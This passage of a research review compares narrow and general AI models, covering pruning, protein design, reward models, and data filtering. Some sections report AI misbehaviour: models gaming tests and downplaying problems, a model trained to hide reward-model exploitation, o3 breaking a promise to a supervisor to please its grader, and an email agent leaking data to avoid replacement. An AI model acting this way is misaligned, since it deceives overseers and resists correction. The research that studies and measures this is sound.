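| Skill | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B combined | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

A few extra bits at the front of the input indicate which skill to use. The combined answer is also the parity of the two simple answers. For example, if both are 1, the number of ones is even, so the combined answer is 0. A network that has learned A and B therefore needs only one more easy step. Without them, it must find all four positions together. Finding three doesn't help, because the fourth bit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged.

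In the real experiment, the string had 64 bits, each of four simple skills used four positions, and the composite skill used all sixteen. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple skills and the composite skill in equal proportions. Of these, 27 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, although five times as many of their examples were composite.

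These networks had two hidden layers, the layers of neurons between input and output. The first layer probably computed the four simple parities and the second combined them. Of 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 learned the composite skill, and they took much longer. A single layer cannot combine results this way, so practice on the simple skills must also help for some other reason, which the researchers do not identify.

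Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Parity is also an extreme case because partial knowledge of it doesn't improve predictions, whereas a model that has learned half the rules of a programming language predicts code better than one that has learned none.

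The extra training that helped consisted entirely of the composite skill's own parts, so the experiment gives no reason to think a specialist needs unrelated skills. A developer who knew all the prerequisites could train on those and still have a fairly narrow system. But nobody has a complete list of what a model must learn before it can write good software. Training on broad text is a way to cover the prerequisites without knowing what they are.

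### From scratch, from a teacher or from a larger network

If a skill does need broad training, a developer might train a general model first and then transfer the skill to a smaller one. Michaud and colleagues tested two ways of doing this: distilling the general model into a smaller one, and pruning the general model, then training it on the narrow task to recover lost performance. They compared both with training a small network from scratch.

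The researchers first used images of handwritten digits, with recognising even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised digits with 98.7% accuracy. They measured how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% on even digits. For networks of the same size, pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and the advantage was greatest for larger networks. Aggressive pruning was also the only method that consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

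For the language test, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B and trained it further on Python text. They compared the pruned models with networks of various sizes that started from random weights. Some of these networks were trained on the text alone, and others also on the outputs of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. For a given size and amount of new text, the pruned models had a much lower loss on Python. The researchers call this result tentative because they did not adjust the training settings to each model's size, so all the models probably performed below their best.

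The pruned models were smaller but not necessarily more specialized. The researchers did not test them outside Python, and random pruning had worked about as well as targeted pruning. Pruning probably did better because the surviving weights were already trained, and those weights may well have kept a lot of unrelated knowledge.

### A penalty that separates entangled skills

Michaud and colleagues also tried training a network so that the wanted skill would occupy fewer neurons before they pruned it. They used a group-sparsity penalty, known as group lasso, which treats all the weights into and out of a neuron as one group:

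total loss = loss on the narrow task + λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights).

The square root gives the length of each group of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has a length of 5, while one with 0.3 and 0.4 has a length of 0.5. Shortening either by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1λ. If the neuron is useful for the narrow task, shortening it also raises the first term of the loss, so training leaves it mostly intact. If it is useless, training shrinks it to zero and the developer can delete it.

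The more common penalty, on the squared weights, would fall by 0.99λ if the first neuron were shortened by 0.1, but by only 0.09λ if the second were. This penalty pushes less on a neuron as its weights shrink, so many neurons end up small but still present.

The researchers tested the penalty on parity networks that had learned two unrelated skills, each made up of three simple ones. They wanted to keep the first skill and remove the second. The two were often entangled, so ordinary pruning tended to leave the second partly recoverable, although this varied a lot with the network's random starting weights. When the researchers trained on the first skill with the penalty for 10,000 steps before pruning, they could delete more neurons without losing that skill, and they could not restore the second at any level of pruning.

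That is much better evidence of removal than ordinary pruning gave, but it comes from tiny networks. In the Llama model, the penalty made pruning less damaging but slightly raised Python loss, and simple pruning followed by recovery training was a more efficient way overall to make a small Python specialist. Michaud and colleagues therefore compared distillation with simple pruning, leaving out the penalty that had removed an unwanted skill from the parity networks.

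### Counting the larger model's training

Pruning also looks cheap because these comparisons leave out the cost of training the general model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, included it. They trained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its weights, and retrained what was left on another 50 billion. For each pruned design, they also trained a randomly initialised copy on the same 50 billion tokens, and another on all 250 billion. These are average accuracies on eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning:

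| What pruning removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers, heads and channels (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
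| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

Channels here are neurons or dimensions of the residual stream. When the pruned model and the model trained from scratch each trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model scored 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points higher, depending on the pruning method. When the model trained from scratch also received the parent's 200 billion tokens, it beat both Minitron methods but scored about a point below the methods that prune single weights. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training from scratch can match coarse pruning but not the finest kind.

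The researchers' own results don't fully fit this division. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA also remove large components, and both still scored slightly higher than the longer training from scratch. Many of these differences are only about a point, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

The two routes also used different amounts of computation, even though they used the same number of tokens. The computation needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and the parent had 8 billion weights while the half-sized models had about 4.5 billion. The pruning route therefore used about 8 × 200 + 4.5 × 50 = 1,825 units, compared with 4.5 × 250 = 1,125 for training from scratch. Training from scratch did about as well as the methods that remove whole components, with almost 40% less computation.

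Pruning single weights kept its advantage even with the longer training, but the pruned models ran no faster than the full model on the hardware that Xu and colleagues used, because the deleted weights become zeros inside matrices of the original size. When they removed about 81% of the parent's weights by deleting layers or channels, the pruned model had almost no advantage over one that started from random weights. A specialist much smaller than its parent may therefore gain little from starting with the parent's weights. However, these tests measured general ability, and a single narrow skill might survive heavier pruning.

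Whether to count the parent model's training as part of the specialist's cost depends on who paid for it. A company that can download a suitable open-weight model has good reason to prune it, since its only expense is the retraining. But somebody still had to train that model, so this doesn't show that the specialist could have been built without a generalist.

### Specialists and generalists in 2026

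Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what a general model's intelligence consists of. If the model has learned many separate, task-specific mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to move the relevant ones into a smaller network. If its abilities come from a single algorithm, it could be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

Tests of current specialists give only indirect evidence on this question, because most are fine-tuned general models. The tests show that specialists often do no better than general models. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for education, includes two specialists built by further training of a large general model. Neither led on either of the two education modules, and general models matched or exceeded their scores within months through ordinary updates. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which requires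 models to interpret visual evidence from experiments, four science specialists averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general models.

These models differ in size and age, so some of the gap may come from stronger base models. Comparing a specialist with a general model of the same size is fairer, but the results of such comparisons conflict. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on medicine did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. Its training had overemphasised components that respond to jargon and had not reorganised what the model knew. However, *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes further training that raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a strength and conditioning exam from 69.6 to 78.5. On another fitness exam,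 a 4-billion-weight specialist scored 52.4, slightly above the 51.6 of the general model twice its size.

Protein design is more informative, because its specialised models learn from proteins and don't start as general language models. A common task is designing a small protein that binds to a chosen target, which can be a first step towards a drug. RFdiffusion, a specialist from 2023, generates the three-dimensional structures of such proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed general models doing this work with reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets.

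The general models have not clearly overtaken the specialists. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 GPT-6.2 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their targets, compared with 19% of 95 designs in the original RFdiffusion paper. OpenAI notes that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's structures and selected the candidates. In a second experiment, which redesigned the loops that small antibodies use to attach to their targets, 128 of 182 new sequences bound.

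General and specialist models are closer in computer tests. On MotifBench, where a model must design a protein around a given structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and the specialist RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models can also follow detailed instructions in ordinary language, such as how many helices a protein should have. Specialists still lead at predicting the structures of complete proteins.

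Protein-design models have also improved since 2023. NVIDIA reports that 63.5% of its Proteina-Complexa model's designs bound one target, a growth-factor receptor, and that 40–50% bound in tests on kinases, a family of enzymes. These targets differ from OpenAI's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, protein design shows that a strong specialist doesn't always need a general language model, probably because protein data contain most of what the task requires. No single source of data contains most of what a model needs to weigh many kinds of experimental evidence.

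General models can also operate specialised ones. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two of Anthropic's general Claude models a 16,000-word protocol and a computing budget, and let them run open-source protein tools for 24 to 48 hours. The Claude models chose which part of each target to bind, which tools to use and which designs to submit, and the specialised tools generated the structures. In laboratory tests, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. On the target RBX1, 28 of 90 designs bound, whereas an open design competition had produced 9 successes from 245 designs.

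Similarly, in medicine, *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that general language models and specialist medical models made better clinical decisions together than either did alone. The specialist models contributed most to analyzing particular types of medical data.

These systems partly resemble the collection of services that Drexler described, except that a general agent chooses and directs the services. This arrangement keeps specialists useful but weakens the safety argument for them. A protein-design model cannot break into computer networks, but it is still dual-use within biology, and its narrowness offers less protection once a general model can run it for someone who lacks the expertise.

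## Can the ability to interpret human preferences be added on its own?

The forum reply to Casper that proposed adding specialised capabilities early gave the example of interpreting human preferences precisely. Developers already train models to do a simple version of this task, predicting which of two answers a person will prefer. Their results give some idea of whether the skill can develop ahead of a model's general ability.

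### Training on comparisons

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that gives a single number, the reward r, to each answer. Training then adjusts the model until its rewards fit the choices people made between pairs of answers. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

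P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has 0.5, the formula gives an 82% probability that a person will prefer A. The loss is 0.20 if the person prefers A and 1.70 if the person prefers B. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability.

The comparisons can come from paid annotators or from what people do for other reasons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one.

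In the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour as it learns to earn higher rewards:

objective = average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the original model.

A larger β means a weaker penalty.

### Adding an ability or selecting among old ones

The mathematics of this objective suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model could already do. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution:

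new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Original probability × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Adequate | 29% | 2 | 2.14 | 63% |
| Excellent | 1% | 4 | 0.55 | 16% |

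The excellent answer becomes sixteen times as likely, but an answer that started at zero probability would stay there whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, and language models give almost every answer some tiny probability. Enough training can therefore make an extremely rare answer common, which in practice may be hard to tell from a new ability. The limit matters when the model never produces the right answer, as with the secret numbers that Tan and colleagues' models failed to learn by reinforcement learning.

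Models may also largely be able to predict preferences before anyone trains them to. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tested whether two models of 4 and 8 billion weights could predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give their answers. They largely could, and training on 160 examples improved the predictions further. Eliciting a latent capability typically takes this few examples. However, the judges were all AI models, so the result may not carry over to human preferences.

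In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on votes from all of StackExchange and another only on votes from its mathematics board. On a test of people's choices between chatbot answers, the first was right 62.8% of the time and the second 62.9%. Votes on mathematics can hardly teach a model what people want from a letter or a recipe, so the result hints that pretraining had already supplied that knowledge. But both models may instead have relied on general qualities such as clarity, which people value in any subject.

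### How much the base model matters

If pretraining supplies most of the skill, weak base models should make weak reward models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10 billion weights, as reward models on the same human comparisons. The chat models' scores on several general benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or higher with the reward models' performance. Replacing the most popular base model with the best one of similar size improved results by 3 to 14%.

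Training the base model to follow instructions also helped. A reward model built on the raw pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9%, while one built on a version trained to follow instructions scored 84.2%. Some of the ability to judge answers therefore seems to come from this training.

General ability matters most when one of the answers is objectively correct. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on their forum votes and tested them on code, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. Training on more votes did not improve the smallest model's results on any of these tests. The middle model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, while the largest improved on all of them.

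On tests of subjective preference, more votes did not help models of any size, and the two larger models did about equally well. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Many human and AI judges favour long, heavily formatted answers, and larger models rely less on such features, which lowers their scores. Once the researchers corrected for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, but only 57% when it was the shorter. A simple model can therefore look fairly good at interpreting preferences when it has mainly learned that people like long answers.

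Specialised training can still take a small model a long way. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four in most categories, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares two specialists from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which learned from the same 26 million comparisons, with two general models of 2025:

| Model | Average of six categories | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
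|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork specialist, 8 billion weights | 84.1 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Skywork specialist, 3 billion weights | 74.7 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The larger specialist had the best average, so in this sense its skill at interpreting preferences was ahead of its general ability. Its lead came from categories such as staying on topic and refusing appropriately, and it was well behind Gemini in mathematics. The smaller specialist nearly matched the larger one in safety and staying on topic but was eight points behind it in mathematics. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models built on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those built on a Llama model ten times the size. The general models in this table are far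 weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

More recent tests of AI judges fit the same pattern. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) measured how well four models could tell good answers from bad ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.57 on math problems, of which they could solve only 8–21%, and between 0.67 and 0.80 on factual questions, of which they could answer 33–80%. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on requests where the model could not improve a flawed answer without a user's feedback.

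Long pieces of work are even harder to judge. The best judge in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), GPT-5.3-codex, detected 54.5% of the faults in how research agents used their tools and 47.5% of the faults in their reports. A small reward model may be good enough to judge tone or relevance, but judging whether a research plan will give people what they want seems to take nearly as much ability as writing the plan.

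A reward model inherits values as well as skill from its base model. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The base models differed in the same way.

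To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 comparisons, most of the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models disappeared, but a Qwen-based one still differed from both. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their method preserved more of the base model. A developer who builds a reward model this way therefore gets a mixture of the annotators' preferences and the base model's existing leanings.

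### Pushing a learned reward too far

Training a model against even a fairly accurate reward model can lead to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. This happens because the model being trained has found answers that the reward model overrates.

The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, where the developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as a confident but invented citation, that earns it a higher reward than any honest answer. With N = 4, the developer has a 0.4% chance of keeping such an answer. With N = 1,000 the chance is 63%, and with N = 5,000 it is over 99%. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but generating more answers makes it more likely that one of them exploits its mistakes.

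Reinforcement learning also searches for high rewards, and it then makes the answers it finds more common. The drift penalty limits this. According to the formula above, an answer that is a million times rarer than an ordinary one becomes equally common once its reward is higher by

ln(1,000,000) ÷ β = 13.8 ÷ β.

With β = 1, the reward model would have to overrate the trick by 13.8 points, but with β = 10 an error of 1.4 points is enough. A strong penalty therefore protects against small errors, but it also keeps the model from learning excellent answers it originally gave very rarely.

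An accurate reward model does not guarantee good results from reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while in training the reward model scores answers from the model being trained, which may be quite different. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted results well, with a correlation of 0.87, when 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers. But when they used 17 of those reward models for reinforcement learning, all the reasonably good ones gave similar results, except that high-scoring ones often failed to help if they came from a different base model than the one being trained.

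More data should remove some of the errors. On tests with planted mistakes and well-written but irrelevant answers, Wang and colleagues' reward models of every size improved steadily with more votes. However, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems that still write the expected test results directly into their programs, train on test data or play down problems to score well. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so, giving other researchers a known case for testing their detection methods.

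### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A model may predict human preferences correctly and still act on something else. During reinforcement learning, its reward depends on a grader, the reward model or automatic test that scores its answers. If the answers users prefer also score highest, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is following the users' preferences or the grader's scoring.

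Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what different parties want. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

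grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants loops.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because the model might have inferred that users shared it.

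They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less from version to version. So the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

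The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish the task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

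| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise. Better knowledge of the leadership's wishes would not have changed that outcome. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

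Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew, and it mostly identified the party that each model had learned to please. It also found a grader gap of 86 points in a model that Redwood Research's training had taught to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers examined whether later versions of o3 had just absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the trend. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was less clear on two of the four main coding tests.

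A better understanding of human preferences could even be a disadvantage in a model like the late version of o3, because it would also help the model work out what its graders will accept. Adding the skill is useful only if training also leads the model to act on the preferences it understands.

### Teaching the principles first

Anthropic approaches this problem by teaching a model the intended principles before training its behaviour. A model spec is a document that explains how a developer wants a model to behave and why. Usually, the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations that follow the spec, but the same conversations may fit several principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and this fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

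In the first experiment, two copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model were given text about different specs. The first copy's spec attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, which included statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

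In a more serious test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can try to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking confidential data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone also did much worse than the combination, so the low rates depended on training on both the principles and examples of acting on them.

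Including reasons in a spec also made a difference. Models commonly failed by reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. One model did this in 20% of its attempts when the spec only stated rules, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

The benefit may be smaller for companies that do much more fine-tuning. With enough examples that included reasoning, one of the models did about as well without midtraining, although both versions then behaved too well for the test to show a difference. The conversations also taught behaviour by example, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through a long run of reinforcement learning like o3's.

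These results support adding knowledge of human intentions early, but only in the sense of before training the model's behaviour. The models had already finished pretraining and had the general ability to understand a document about values. The results don't suggest that a developer could have added that ability to a much weaker model.

### Speeding up only the useful abilities

Some AI safety researchers want to speed up the development of a wider set of abilities that alignment research needs, such as judging philosophical arguments or making strategic decisions where nobody can check the answer. They expect AI systems to do much of this research. AI companies already invest so heavily in mathematics, coding and AI research that outsiders can add little there, but a good dataset on a neglected subject might help a lot. Supporters also expect the gains to stay fairly narrow, since training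 on one type of task often does little for others. For example, training could make models much better at debating ethics in a rare language such as Ainu without making them better at it in English.

Critics doubt that these abilities are so separate. Poor judgement on messy questions holds back research on both AI capabilities and alignment, so improving it would probably speed up both. Techniques developed for one purpose can also serve others. Asking a model to think step by step began as a way to get more careful answers, and it influenced the development of today's reasoning models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was partly an attempt at alignment, but it also made language models more useful in general. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI cannot speed up much, such as passing laws. Finally, a system that is good at alignment research is of limited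 use if nobody can trust it to do that research honestly.

Supporters reply that most alignment research has some side effects, which have to be weighed against the benefits. Some worry more about abilities that companies are not already training and that could help a system escape human control, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it.

The main disagreement is whether anyone can improve a narrow ability with a method that would not work just as well for other abilities. The studies of reward models do not settle this. They show that general ability helps a model predict preferences, but none tested whether learning to predict preferences improves general ability. Teaching a model the contents of one developer's spec is probably among the safer additions, because those contents have few other uses. The technique is less specific, since in the cheese experiment it instilled whichever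 values the researchers had written down.

### Whether a model must know a harm to handle it well

People also have preferences about what a model should refuse, and a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise the requests it should turn down. Several studies of toxic text support this concern. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, models that saw less toxic text in pretraining were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond to it properly.

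Rathi and Radford tested whether the same is true of a filtered capability. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-weight models, including those trained without medical text, to refuse common health questions and answer other requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both types. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with loss masking, which had medical tokens in its input but was not trained to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

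Filtering whole documents worked badly. The resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse requests but not to tell which ones it should refuse.

Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to how easy the distinction is. A model that has never trained on medical words only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to distinguish because it mostly combines ordinary words in a hostile way, and the model has seen those words many times in harmless sentences. This would also help explain the poor result for document filtering, since many medical words remained in the documents the filter kept, which would make the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar words less clear.

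They checked the explanation by training linear probes on the models' activations. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But they were worse than the unfiltered model's probes at a distinction within medicine, telling text on neurology from text on infectious diseases.

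That is good enough for a developer who wants the model to refuse every question on a subject, but it is a problem for dual-use subjects, where the right answer depends on those distinctions. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned could still explain why a request was dangerous because they had kept the relevant knowledge. A model that has never learned any virology may be able to refuse all questions about viruses, but it would struggle to explain how a vaccine works while refusing to explain how to make a virus spread more easily.

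## Can a missing capability come back through context, tools or reasoning?

A model that has never learned any virology can still read a virology paper that a user pastes into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. A capable model might also work out things nobody taught it, by connecting facts scattered through harmless training text or by reasoning from general principles. None of this requires fine-tuning, so relearning tests do not measure it.

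### Knowledge and skill

How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants to remove knowledge or a skill. Knowledge means facts and procedures, such as the result of an experiment or the steps of a laboratory protocol. A skill is an ability, such as planning, programming or persuasion. Filtering suits knowledge better, because a specialised fact appears in only a few recognisable documents, whereas a model learns a skill from many kinds of text, most of which the developer wants to keep.

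If a developer filtered every article on computer security out of the training data, for example, a model would still learn much of the skill of finding security flaws from ordinary code. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name and then copies in whatever the user types. A longer name overwrites neighbouring data, which an intruder may be able to exploit. To notice this, a model has to work out what the code does with an unusual input, as programmers do when they look for ordinary bugs.

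In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a forum thread about the *Deep Ignorance* filtering experiments, O'Brien asks how much offensive security knowledge developers could filter out without making models worse at other software engineering. O'Brien thinks this could be difficult, but had expected the same of biology. One reader thought models would find and patch a flaw more easily than they would find and exploit it, because a working exploit takes several steps in the right order with little feedback along the way. If so, filtering might remove some specialised knowledge of exploits but leave the ability to find flaws, which defenders also need. But exploits also require planning a long series of steps, a general skill that developers want models to get better at. Another reader doubted that companies would accept a filter that weakened programming, since coding is one of the main commercial reasons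 for building these systems.

### Material supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous knowledge they had not learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers in their forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The models took the test twice, once closed-book with only the questions and once open-book with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

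The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap on the open-book test may exist because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

The open-book test works like a search tool that always returns the right passage. Real searches also return irrelevant and contradictory material, so the test probably overstates how easily a filtered model could recover knowledge this way. It also requires little more than careful reading, because each answer is in a single abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, and the model would add little. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so for a project that involves reading hundreds of papers,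 deciding which to believe and explaining the result to a beginner. The test did not cover such projects, where a model could save a person a great deal of work.

Skills seem harder to supply in a prompt than facts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes language models with up to 13 billion weights, trained only on text from before 1931. Such models should know nothing about digital computers. The researchers showed them a few example Python functions, then gave them 100 attempts to write each new function. The models solved only problems that needed a single line of code or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

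Models of the same design trained on modern web text did far better. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily as they got larger, so a much larger model might learn more from the same examples. A few examples also teach less than a textbook would, so the experiment doesn't show what a strong model could learn from a textbook.

### Facts scattered through the training data

A filter usually checks documents one at a time, so it cannot catch a hazardous fact spread over many harmless documents. For instance, several documents might each give the distance from an unnamed city to a different well-known one, and together these distances could identify the city even though no single document does.

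*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability by fine-tuning models on five tasks whose data implied a piece of information without stating it. Afterwards, the models could state that information and use it in other tasks without writing out any reasoning. This sometimes worked even when the models failed to infer the information from the same kind of examples in a prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models used facts from earlier training to interpret examples they saw later.

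These experiments show that models can combine scattered evidence, but the researchers designed the data to point towards a particular conclusion. A web corpus with its virology removed hasn't been arranged that way, though it may still contain what one reader of O'Brien's thread called "shadows" of the missing knowledge. For explosives, these could include general physics, engineering principles, and news stories and novels that mention bombs. The same reader suggested testing filtered models with indirect questions that describe what a device does without naming it.

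If a filtered model can state a fact that the filter was meant to exclude, researchers may find it hard to tell whether the model inferred the fact or learned it from text the filter missed. Levine and colleagues tried to exclude everything written after 1930, but their largest model could still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. They attribute this to later text that got past their filter.

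Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not solve the problem. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can put together from them. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean, so a user can restore the concept by describing it. In symbols, if M is the original model and M̂ is the one that has unlearned the concept, then

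M̂(description + question) ≈ M(question).

The developer could prevent this by also removing "big" and "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras. This is the entanglement problem again, and it would equally affect a model whose training data never included tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it.

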